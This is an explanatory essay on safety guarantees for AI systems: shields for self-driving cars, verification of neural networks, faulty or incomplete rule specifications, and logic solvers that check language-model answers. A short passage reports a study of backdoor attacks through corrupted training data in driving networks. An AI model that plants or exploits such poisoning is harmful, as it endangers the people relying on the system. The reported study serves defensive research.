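The water-tank shield blocks every action that could possibly lead to a violation. In traffic, nearly every action carries some risk, so a shield this strict might never let the car leave its parking space. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields that should keep the total probability of disaster below a chosen limit. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.)

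A common shield design compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if the added risk is too high. Heck and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee any limit on the total risk. Suppose a car makes 100 decisions and its total risk of crashing must not exceed 10%. At each decision, the safest action carries a 0.1% risk of a crash and a faster one carries 0.2%. Always choosing the safest action gives a total risk of 9.5%. A shield that allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one would allow the faster action every time, which can raise the total risk to 18.1%.

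They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it. For example, suppose a car arrives at junction A or B with equal probability. At each junction it can turn safely or make a turn that always ends in a crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. An agent that makes the bad turn at only one of the junctions stays within the limit, but an agent that makes it at both always crashes.

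When the car reaches A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at B. To keep every agent within the limit, it must block the bad turn at one of the junctions, even though this interferes with an agent that was acceptable. Heck and colleagues construct shields that settle such choices and guarantee the limit, but making these shields permissive can require a large record of past situations and actions. The guarantee still depends on the model's probabilities being correct.

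### The pedestrians a detector misses

Even a perfect shield can't stop a car for a pedestrian who never appears in its input. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule is perfect but the detector misses the pedestrian in 2% of 10,000 encounters. In those 200 encounters, the pedestrian won't trigger the shield to block "go". If fog or a new camera raises the miss rate to 10%, the number rises to 1,000. The proof is equally valid in both cases, because it covers only the pedestrians that the detector reports.

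Not all of these encounters would end in a collision, since the driving network might brake on its own. But if the network relies on the same detector as the shield, it will miss the same people.

A second detector helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. If it also misses 2% of pedestrians and its errors are independent of the first one's, both miss the pedestrian in 4 of the 10,000 encounters (0.02 × 0.02). If it instead misses half of the pedestrians that the first one misses, 100 encounters remain unprotected. Fog can easily make both detectors miss the same person, so engineers have to measure how often they fail together.

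### Proving things about concepts

Engineers can try to prove that a network itself behaves well instead of guarding it with a shield. Suppose a network f turns camera images into driving commands and must slow the car for stop signs. Stop signs are as hard to define in pixels as pedestrians are.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network for the definition. This specification network, g, has only to recognise stop signs, and the requirement becomes

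if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x

A program translates both networks into one large logical formula and searches for an image that violates the requirement. If it finds one, engineers can study it as an example of the failure, and if it establishes that none exists, the requirement is proved. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on Marabou, an existing verification tool, and tried it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits.

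The phrase "every image" includes patterns of random dots that no camera would record, and a violation found among them has little practical value. Xie and colleagues suggest limiting the search with another network that recognises realistic images, though the proof then depends on that network too. They also recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, because two similar networks might overlook the same signs.

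Marconato and colleagues warn that wrongly grounded concepts undermine this kind of verification. For example, the extractor that reports every pedestrian as a red light never reports a pedestrian, so the requirement "if the system reports a pedestrian, the car stops" holds for every possible image. A proof of this requirement would be correct, but it would not establish how the car treats people on the road.

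### Small changes to an image

Other proofs concern stability. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can completely change a network's output. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) check whether this can happen in a system that combines networks with probabilistic rules.

In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses between accelerating and braking. The rule requires braking if there is a red light or a car in front. Braking always satisfies it, and accelerating does so only if the road is clear. The probability of obeying the rule is therefore

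p = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

With the paper's values of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, p = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The system passes for an image if p stays above 0.5 for every version within a fixed distance of the original.

There are infinitely many such versions, so the method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose it finds that small changes can move braking between 0.6 and 0.9, accelerating between 0.1 and 0.4, a red light between 0.3 and 0.4, and a car between 0.7 and 0.9. The worst value of each gives

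p ≥ 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.606

This is above 0.5, so the image passes. The bound is a little too pessimistic, because the probabilities of accelerating and braking add up to 1 and can't both be at their lowest. With braking at 0.6, accelerating must be at 0.4, and p is at least 0.624. A method with pessimistic bounds like this never passes an unstable system, but it may fail to pass a stable one.

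Exact bounds would avoid this but take far more computation. In the worst case, a program has to try every combination of highest and lowest values, about two million for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA. Manginas and colleagues show that their approximate method scales exponentially better than exact solvers. They applied it to real driving data with two six-layer convolutional networks, which are shallower than ResNet-18, the standard 18-layer image network from the Warcraft experiments.

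An image can pass even if the networks misclassify it. Suppose they fail to detect a red light and give "red light", "car in front" and "brake" a probability of only 0.05 each. Then p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.91. If small changes to the image hardly affect these values, the method certifies that the car reliably obeys the rule, even though it drives through the red light. The certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and thick fog changes an image by much more than the permitted distance.

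### Corrupted training data

A network can also fail because someone has tampered with its training data. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, measured how much rules protect against this. They compared DeepProbLog with a plain network on computer-generated traffic scenes, using the same image-processing part and the same corrupted training data for both. The table shows how often the corruption produced each wrong action, as a range over several experiments.

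| Wrong action | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| move forward and stop at once | 42% to 99.7% | 0% |
| move forward | 51% to 98% | 59% to 97% |
| stop | 52% to 98% | 48% to 98% |

Moving forward and stopping at once contradicts the rules, so DeepProbLog never did it. The other two actions are legitimate in some scenes, and for these the rules made almost no difference. The corruption had affected the concepts, and DeepProbLog then used the rules to derive a permitted action from them. On clean images, both systems chose correctly in about 83% of scenes, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

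Rules exclude some outputs but don't select the correct one from the rest. In the two-concept driving example, K permits four of the eight combinations of red light, pedestrian and label. If the scene contains only a red light, three of those four are wrong, including "no red light, no pedestrian, go". How well rules protect against errors therefore depends on how many wrong answers they permit, whether the cause is tampering, fog or an ordinary mistake.

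### From the parts to the whole

If certifying an entire system is infeasible, Marra and colleagues suggest settling for bounds on probabilities, certificates for individual components, or conditional guarantees, which hold only within stated operating conditions. They consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees on components extend to the entire system. Renkhoff and colleagues likewise found that existing methods could partly check the neural and symbolic parts separately, but that some systems combining them needed new methods.

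In simple cases, adding the failure rates of a system's parts gives an upper limit on the failure rate of the whole. Suppose that in daylight and dry weather, the detector misses 2% of pedestrians, the model of the car's braking is wrong in 0.5% of encounters, and the software fails in 0.1%. If a proof shows that the car stops whenever none of these failures occurs, then the car fails to stop in at most 2.6% of encounters. This holds even if the failures tend to occur together, because overlap can only lower the total.

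The proof contributes nothing to the 2.6%, so further work on it wouldn't make the car safer. The largest share comes from the detector, whose miss rate has to be measured. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss, all under the conditions the guarantee is meant to cover.

The figures also have to apply to the same conditions. A shield might need a pedestrian to be detected 40 metres away for the car to stop in time, while the detector's 2% miss rate was measured on images of people at 15 metres. The car could then fail to stop even though each component met its own requirement.

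A car's own behaviour can cause a similar mismatch. If the test images come from human drivers who slow down near parked vans, few of the images will show a pedestrian stepping out in front of a fast-moving car. A car that passes vans at full speed will encounter more of these scenes, so the measured miss rate may no longer apply.

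## Specification: whether the right rule can be written down

Shields, proofs and constraint layers all start from a rule that somebody has written. Marra and colleagues point out that a guarantee covers what users want only if the formal specification captures what they want. Otherwise, a model can provably satisfy its specification and still behave in a way nobody intended.

A rule can be wrong in several ways, each with its own consequences on the road.

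| Fault | Rule given to the car | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | stop exactly for red lights and pedestrians | a flooded underpass | the car drives into the water |
| False in some cases | at a green light, crossing traffic has stopped | another driver runs the red light | the car sets off into that driver's path |
| Too strict | never cross a solid line | a broken-down van blocks the lane | the car waits behind the van indefinitely |
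| Out of date | the limit on this street is 50 km/h | the town has lowered it to 30 | the car drives at 50 |
| In conflict | stop at red lights; make way for ambulances | an ambulance comes up behind the car at a red light | no action obeys both rules |
| No sharp boundary | keep a safe distance | a motorway in the rain | the car keeps whatever distance an engineer chose |

In every row but the fifth, the car obeys its rules, so a count of violations would show nothing wrong.

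Conflicts between rules are the easiest fault to find, because a solver can search for a combination of concepts that leaves no permitted action. If nobody runs that search, a constraint layer may divide by zero when it rescales probabilities that are all zero. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that incompatible hard constraints also make training numerically unstable.

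A contradiction can stop a symbolic reasoner from answering, since in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (2025) tested this on a knowledge base about cancer-causing chemicals with 10% inconsistency. Four programs that learn definitions from such data produced no results when they used Pellet, a symbolic reasoner. All four reached an average F1 of 1.00 with a neural reasoner, though its answers come without a proof.

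The other five faults leave the formula consistent, so someone has to compare it with real roads to find them. Recordings of careful drivers can reveal some of these faults. If most of the drivers cross the solid line to pass the van, the rule is probably too strict. Recordings help less with floods, because few recordings include one.

### Exceptions nobody listed

An engineer can add floods to K, then fallen trees, loose horses and sinkholes, but someone will always think of another hazard. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, met this difficulty when he tried to give programs common sense as logical sentences, and in *Circumscription* he calls it the qualification problem. For example, a person can use a rowboat to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule nearly impossible to apply, and people can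 still think of others.

His remedy was to reason by default. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. A similar rule for the car would be

(red light ∧ ¬exception) → stop

where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The car assumes that there is no exception until it has evidence of one, such as a police officer waving it through. The new fact then cancels the conclusion that it must stop. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion.

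McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and outside puzzles he regarded it as a conjecture. If the car assumes that a road is passable unless something blocks it, it will drive into floodwater that its sensors miss. Engineers could instead have the car stop unless it can rule out every hazard, but then it would hardly move. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a railway crossing.

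McCarthy didn't think probabilities would solve the problem either, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider a sea monster, let alone its probability. Probabilities can help a carmaker with common exceptions more than he allowed, since it can count how often police officers direct traffic, but it can't count an exception that nobody has thought of.

Later researchers looked for more practical versions. In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, Ginsberg and Smith attach to each action a set of constraints that could block it, though someone still has to write those constraints. They say this approach avoids conceptual and computational difficulties in earlier solutions.

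### Words without sharp edges

Someone who knows every fact about a road might still be unable to say what "safe distance" requires there. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) illustrates this problem in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* with a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argues that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction can't settle the debatable cases, because someone must first decide whether, for example, roller skates count as vehicles.

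In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart calls this feature open texture and argues that more detailed rules couldn't remove it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. The park rule protects peace and quiet, but nobody decides whether that matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car until the question comes up. If lawmakers fixed the definition of "vehicle" beforehand, they would be settling such questions "in the dark".

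An engineer who writes a formal rule has to do exactly that. Suppose the engineer defines a safe distance as the gap that prevents a collision if the car in front suddenly brakes:

d = v × t + v² / (2a) − v² / (2b)

Here v is the speed of both cars, t is the reaction time of the car behind, and a and b are the braking strengths of the car behind and the car in front. At 100 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the gap is 28 metres if both cars brake equally hard. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the one behind at only 6, the gap is 44 metres, and if the one behind brakes at only 4, it is 76 metres. Physics supplies the formula, but the engineer has to decide how pessimistic to be about the brakes. Other drivers would constantly cut in front of a car that kept a 76-metre gap in heavy traffic.

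Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller objected that a rule can give the wrong result even in a clear case. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, recounts Fuller's example of patriots who want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but a rule meant to keep the park peaceful hardly needs to exclude it. K has the same problem when a traffic light has been stuck on red for an hour, because the light is clearly red and K still requires the car to wait.

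Hart still thought exact rules work well when one fact matters so much that few other circumstances change the verdict. His main example is killing, where exceptions such as self-defence are few and fairly easy to state. Exact rules also work when having a rule matters more than its content, as with the side of the road people drive on. Much of traffic law fits one of these two cases.

The law often requires "reasonable care". Hart's typical example is to stop, look and listen where traffic is likely. This usually causes only a short delay, but that delay could kill a man who is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Reasonable care therefore depends on what a precaution would sacrifice, so no fixed list of actions can replace the standard.

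### The work of writing and maintaining rules

Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, showed how much work it takes to write down even fairly exact knowledge. *Knowledge Engineering* traces the problem back to DENDRAL, an early program that worked out molecular structures. Its builders found that putting chemical knowledge into the program was a bottleneck. For example, they had written the atomic weight of carbon into the code and had to change the code when they came across new elements or isotopes.

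Neuro-symbolic systems keep the rules separate from the code, which makes each change easier but doesn't reduce the number of changes. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes XCON, a system the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines. Over seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new language for its successor.

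XCON dealt with one company's products, whereas traffic rules differ between countries. Any new rule can conflict with an old one, and a set of 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs that might conflict. A solver can help check those pairs, but people have to find the rules that are missing or no longer true.

### What wrong rules do to a network

Faulty rules can also damage the concepts a network learns. Suppose the training data include a flooded underpass with the correct label, "stop", but K is incomplete and allows the car to stop only for a red light or a pedestrian. If the extractor correctly gives each of these a low probability, such as 0.1, then P(stop) is 0.19 and the training loss is −ln 0.19, or 1.66. If it instead gives a probability of 0.99 to a pedestrian who isn't there, the loss falls to 0.009, so training pushes the extractor toward this error.

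*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* calls this the program pitfall and gives an example from CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. The rules for one puzzle were inadequate, so they produced a wrong answer even though a prompted model had identified the relationships correctly. A network trained with Scallop reached the right answer by inventing the fact that "Benjamin is the son of Timothy".

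The harm a faulty rule does depends on how strictly the system applies it. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, compared strict rules with weighted ones, which make a combination of concepts less probable without excluding it. One task was a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, a choice between stopping and driving forward, and traffic rules written by experts. The other used three binary digits and a rule that was sometimes false, because it listed only the usual combinations and the data also contained others. The table gives F1 scores for concepts and accuracy for labels, both out of 100.

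| Use of the extra rules | Driving: concepts | Driving: labels | Digits: concepts | Digits: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DeepProbLog) | 30.9 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 99.9 |
| Strict | 33.0 | 76.6 | 52.0 | 99.97 |
| Weighted | 36.2 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 99.99 |

Applying the sometimes-false rule strictly lowered the digit concept scores by about 25 points but left the labels almost perfect, so someone checking only the labels would have missed the damage. Giving the rule a weight avoided the loss but brought no real gain, since concept scores varied by more than 20 points between training runs both without the rule and with the weighted one. The expert traffic rules helped a little, and more when weighted.

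Song and Hoehndorf also measured the effect of leaving rules out. A network that learned digits from their sums had a concept score of 49.8 with a full set of weighted rules and 22.2 with none. Removing only the rule about the order of the two digits lowered the score from 49.8 to 26.0. Most of the benefit depended on that one rule, which resolved an ambiguity the sums left open, so the number of rules in a system is a poor measure of how complete its knowledge is.

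An inaccurate rule can still be better than none. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) constrained how a network's average output could vary with one input. The researchers deliberately chose a family of curves that had the right general shape, a repeating wave, but couldn't match the true curve exactly. The constrained networks still did better than unconstrained ones at every training set size tested, and handled a shift in the test data better. With few examples, a roughly correct shape gives the network information it can't easily learn from the data.

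Marra and colleagues warn that faulty constraints can push solutions away from the data. The strict digit rule did this by giving zero probability to combinations that occurred, while the repeating wave was close to the truth.

### Rules that can give way

Weighting the rule could have helped with the dark traffic light, where a strict rule that exactly one of red and green is lit turned a correct reading into "green". In Song and Hoehndorf's method, breaking a rule of weight λ multiplies a combination's probability by e^(−λ). The extractor had given the correct reading, "neither red nor green", a probability of 0.9506. A weight of 2 reduces this to 0.9506 × 0.135 = 0.129, which becomes 0.72 after rescaling. With a weight of 5, the rescaled probability is only 0.12, and the system again reports green.

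The lower weight gives worse results when the traffic light is working. When the network gave 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, the strict rule excluded "both". With a weight of 2, "both" keeps a probability of 0.13. Red alone is still the most probable reading, but "both" is now possible, so no proof can rule it out for every image.

In return, small errors in the weights do limited harm. Song and Hoehndorf prove that if the total penalty for any combination is wrong by at most 0.1, its probability under the weighted rules alone changes by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. A single false strict rule can do unlimited damage by this measure, because it gives zero probability to something that happens. The limit also doesn't protect against a misleading rule with a large weight. When they added such a rule to the digit task, the system increasingly favoured the wrong reading as the weight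 rose. They conclude that fixed weights can't identify unreliable knowledge.

Engineers can instead rank the rules. Suppose "don't hit anyone" comes first, "make way for ambulances" second and "stop at red lights" third. If an ambulance approaches from behind at a red light, the car moves forward as long as it endangers nobody. People can read and debate this ranking more easily than a weight of 2 or 5.

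Only the top rule keeps its full guarantee. The car now stops at red lights unless a higher rule requires otherwise, so a false siren detection can make it run a red light. A strict ranking also allows no trade-offs. If the top rule were to minimise the risk to people, even a tiny reduction in risk would outweigh every lower rule. Engineers would have to set a level of acceptable risk, which requires the kind of judgement the ranking was meant to avoid.

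### Rules learned from data

A system could also correct its own rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) describes one that proposes rules to fix a neural model's mistakes and keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on a separate set of examples. This removes many bad rules, but it could also remove good ones for rare dangers. If those examples contain no floods, a rule about flooded underpasses does not improve accuracy, so the system discards it.

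*WALL-E 2.0* (2025) is stricter and deletes a rule after its first error. It would delete "stop at red lights" the first time a police officer waved a car through one. A rule that is right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 uses (0.999^1000). The paper acknowledges that its learning process can't handle randomness.

Learning is much easier when someone has already narrowed down the possibilities. In *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025), a system had to identify which arithmetic operation connected its inputs to its outputs. It always chose correctly from up to five candidates, but the right operation was always among them. The test therefore doesn't address the qualification problem, which concerns conditions that nobody has listed.

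Unlike a hand-written rule, a rule learned from data has a training distribution, so engineers can't assume that it holds in new conditions.

Experts don't have this limitation, since they know that cars should stay out of floodwater without needing footage of a flood. Data can still help them decide which rules to review. For instance, *Π-NeSy* (2025) can compare rule settings chosen in advance with those learned from examples, and an expert could then review the ones that differ. But experts can overlook the same exceptions as their colleagues, and with a system like XCON they would have about 60 changed rules to check every week.

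### Traffic law as software

In Larkin's article on machine-readable traffic law, Ignite by FORVIA HELLA and the Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies have demonstrated software that continuously checks a vehicle's behaviour against the translated rules. The article says this could give regulators "deterministic evidence" of why a car made every decision, and could become one of the most significant advances in certifying automated vehicles. Both companies stand to profit if carmakers adopt the software, so the forecast needs support from people with no financial stake in it.

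Some of the benefits are plausible. If a town lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30, an engineer can change one entry and send it to every car. A car that crosses a border can load the new country's rules. Speed limits, parking bans and rules about which side to drive on are also the kind of exact rule that Hart thought worked well.

Suppose a simplified traffic law requires drivers to stop at red lights unless a police officer directs otherwise, and to take reasonable care at all times. The first requirement can be written as McCarthy's kind of default rule, with the officer's signal as the exception. "Reasonable care" can't be translated this way. Programmers could replace it with a list of precautions, including a minimum distance of 44 metres at 100 km/h, but they would then be choosing a level of risk that the law left open. The same is true if a language model drafts the formula.

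The car's log might later contain the entry "distance 45 metres, minimum 44, compliant". That would be deterministic evidence that the car followed the formula, but a court could still find that keeping a distance of 45 metres in thick fog was not reasonable care.

Hart describes a legal technique that would suit such cases. A legislature sets a general standard, such as "safe systems of work", and an expert body turns it into specific rules for each industry. A traffic authority could set following distances this way, with different figures for rain and fog, and revise them after accidents. Carmakers would then have an exact rule to enforce, and a public body would be responsible for choosing 44 metres.

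## Formal rules around language models

Unlike the car in the earlier examples, which has two concepts and one formula, a large language model has no list of concepts and formulas. It writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. Proving properties of the network itself is infeasible because, as Guo and colleagues note, the effort of verifying a network grows exponentially with its depth and width.

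Engineers enforce formal rules from outside the language model. They can block tokens that would break a rule, use a solver to answer questions that the model has translated into logic, or use a proof checker to accept or reject proofs that the model writes.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Constrained generation resembles the constraint layers for classifiers, except that it has to act before the output is complete. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, such as 5+7. Suppose the model has written "1+2" and the two most likely next tokens are "+" and "2". ChopChop blocks the plus sign because it would leave the even number 2 in the sum, so no continuation could meet the request. It allows another 2 because the text can still become 1+221, which has two odd terms and a total of 222.

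To make this decision, the program builds a compact description of all the possible completions of the unfinished text, removes those that break the rules, and checks whether any remain. If none remain, the program deletes the last token and the model generates another.

Nagy and colleagues tested three small code-writing models on rewriting a short program as an equivalent one and on writing functions in TypeScript, a language that labels each value with a type, such as number or text. A function counted as a success if it compiled, meaning it passed the language's own checks. The table sums the results of runs at five levels of randomness.

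| Model | Rewriting, free | Rewriting, constrained | TypeScript, free | TypeScript, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 214 of 360 | 274 of 360 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 13 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 308 of 360 | 339 of 360 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 13 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 259 of 360 | 319 of 360 |

Constrained runs mostly fail because the model can't finish in time. For example, a model may declare a value constant and later start to generate code that changes it. ChopChop blocks the change, but the code written so far depends on it, and the model often fills the remaining space with blanks or comments.

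Compiling is also a weak requirement. One task asks for the next perfect square above a number N. A function that returns N would compile, because N is a number, but it would never give the right answer. One model constrained only by grammar rules wrote an English sentence that happened to parse as a series of function calls. To enforce more than form, someone has to state in logic what the text is supposed to achieve.

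### A refund rule in logic

An airline's chatbot has to tell customers whether they can get a refund, and no rule about grammar or types settles that. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), an early design for such questions, used a language model to translate the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, which adds words like "every" and "some" to the connectives used so far. A theorem prover then worked out whether the conclusion followed. The translation step is called autoformalization, and *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls it crucial because solvers are reliable but need their input in a precise logical format.

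Suppose the airline's policy reads: "Passengers get a refund if we cancel their flight or delay it by more than three hours, unless they accept another flight." A correct translation is

refund ⇔ (cancelled ∨ delay > 3) ∧ ¬accepted

A customer writes that the airline cancelled her flight and that she accepted the replacement. The chatbot replies that she can have a refund. A model translates the facts as "cancelled ∧ accepted" and the reply as "refund". A solver then searches for a case in which the policy and the facts hold but the reply is false. The reply is valid if there is no such case, and it contradicts the policy if the policy, the facts and the reply can't all be true together.

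Here "accepted" is true, so the right-hand side of the formula is false and there is no refund. The solver reports that the reply is invalid, so the airline can stop it before the customer reads it.

Now suppose the model misplaces a bracket when it translates the policy, so that "unless" applies only to delays.

| Step | Correct translation | Misplaced bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | refund ⇔ (cancelled ∨ delay > 3) ∧ ¬accepted | refund ⇔ cancelled ∨ (delay > 3 ∧ ¬accepted) |
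| Facts | cancelled, accepted | cancelled, accepted |
| Chatbot's reply | refund | refund |
| Verdict | invalid | valid |

In the last column, the solver correctly derived a refund from the formula, but the formula misstates the airline's policy. The two versions differ only for passengers who accepted another flight after a cancellation, so test questions about anyone else would not expose the error.

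The grounding problem also arises when a model translates language into logic. The solver can apply a formula perfectly even if the formula doesn't match the sentence it came from, just as the car could follow K perfectly while its "red light" concept responded to pedestrians. The model must also translate the customer's message correctly. If she writes only "I flew out the next morning", the model has to infer whether she accepted another flight or bought a new ticket.

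People can read a formula, unlike the weights of a concept extractor, but reading formal rules accurately is hard. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to policies governing who may access what in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a plain-language summary that a program had checked for accuracy.

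### Catching mistranslations

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes typical mistakes in translating sentences into formulas. A model may write a formula that goes further than the sentence, fit the formula only to common cases, or leave out part of the sentence. Some sentences are ambiguous and so have no single correct formula.

To look for errors, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a model translate a legal rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they weren't, the researchers had a model try to find and repair the faulty step. They applied this method to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

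After repair, the rules that still failed the check had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. These figures are estimates, because another language model measured the change by comparing the original English with the back-translation. The check seems to catch real errors, but the rules that passed had also changed somewhat in meaning.

Amrollahi and colleagues stress that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. In the misplaced bracket example, a model could accurately translate the wrong formula back into English as "passengers get a refund if we cancel their flight, or if we delay it by more than three hours and they decline another". Translating this sentence again gives the same wrong formula, so the check passes. An employee who compared the sentence with the original English would be more likely to notice the error.

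In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a checker for chatbots that combines several such precautions and is sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS). The service translates a company's policy into a formula once, in advance, so that the company's experts can correct the translation. A solver can also generate test cases from the formula. For the refund rule, one might be "cancelled, accepted, refund", which an employee who knows the policy would recognise as wrong. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models translate the answer separately, and by default the service gives a verdict only if all three translations agree.

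In the researchers' example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly says that she can't afford it. The usual senior price is $35.75, including a processing fee and tax, but the park also sells one-dollar credits for 60 cents each. Using 15 of them reduces her discount but still brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this option. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, missed it and accepted the chatbot's answer.

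### End-to-end results

An and colleagues compared the service with language models that judged answers without a solver. The test contained 1,131 valid answers and 558 invalid ones.

| Checker | Valid answers approved | Other answers wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) |
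| Three language models, all must agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) |

The researchers emphasise "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. The service scores 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689), but a checker could score 100% by rejecting every answer. A customer might care more about the share of approvals that are wrong, which was 5.6% for the service (10 of 179) and 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (49 of 671). The relative difference between these rates is much smaller than that between the counts of wrong approvals.

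AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. In this test, the default setting detected about one valid answer in seven. A company may still want a checker this strict if a wrong approval could lead to a lawsuit, but people or other software must then handle the answers it doesn't approve. Ambiguous translations remain a practical problem, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that rewrites the descriptions of a policy's variables to make such translations rarer.

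The solver helped much more in the experiments in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into logic once. Smaller models then extracted the facts from each question, and a solver applied the rules. The table compares this method with giving the same models the policy text and asking for the answer directly. It shows results for the largest and smallest of the four models tested.

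| Task | GPT-OSS 120B alone | GPT-OSS 120B with solver | Granite 8B alone | Granite 8B with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline ticket and baggage costs | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The solver also made the answers more stable. When the researchers reworded the airline questions but kept their meaning, the larger model's accuracy fell to 27% without the solver and stayed at 98% with it.

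The tax results suggest that the main problem was the translation of the rules. All four models scored exactly 31% with the solver, although they differ greatly in size and their airline scores ranged from 61% to 100%. If misread facts were the main problem, the tax scores should have differed too. All four systems used the same translated tax rules, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. The solver probably applied an incomplete tax code correctly and therefore got more than two thirds of the answers wrong.

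On workplace conduct, the solver did almost nothing. The hard part is deciding whether a message is, for example, harassment, and the language model makes that judgement with or without the solver.

The comparison may be unfair to the models working alone. Their answers to the airline questions averaged only 63 tokens, which leaves little room to write out a calculation, and none of the four was among the strongest models of 2026.

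Adding a solver often made results worse on contracts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements and asked whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. They compared each model's direct answer with two methods that first translated the texts into logic. The model then reasoned about the formulas in one method, and the solver Z3 did so in the other.

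| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons about formulas | Solver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

With the solver, two of the five models scored below the 48% that always answering "neither" would achieve. Wang and colleagues identify translation as the main bottleneck. Contracts leave a lot unsaid, and a solver uses only what someone has written down. For example, one clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This rules out using the information for purposes not stated in the agreement, but only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. People disagree about such cases too, and the study's two annotators chose the same label only 81% of the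 time.

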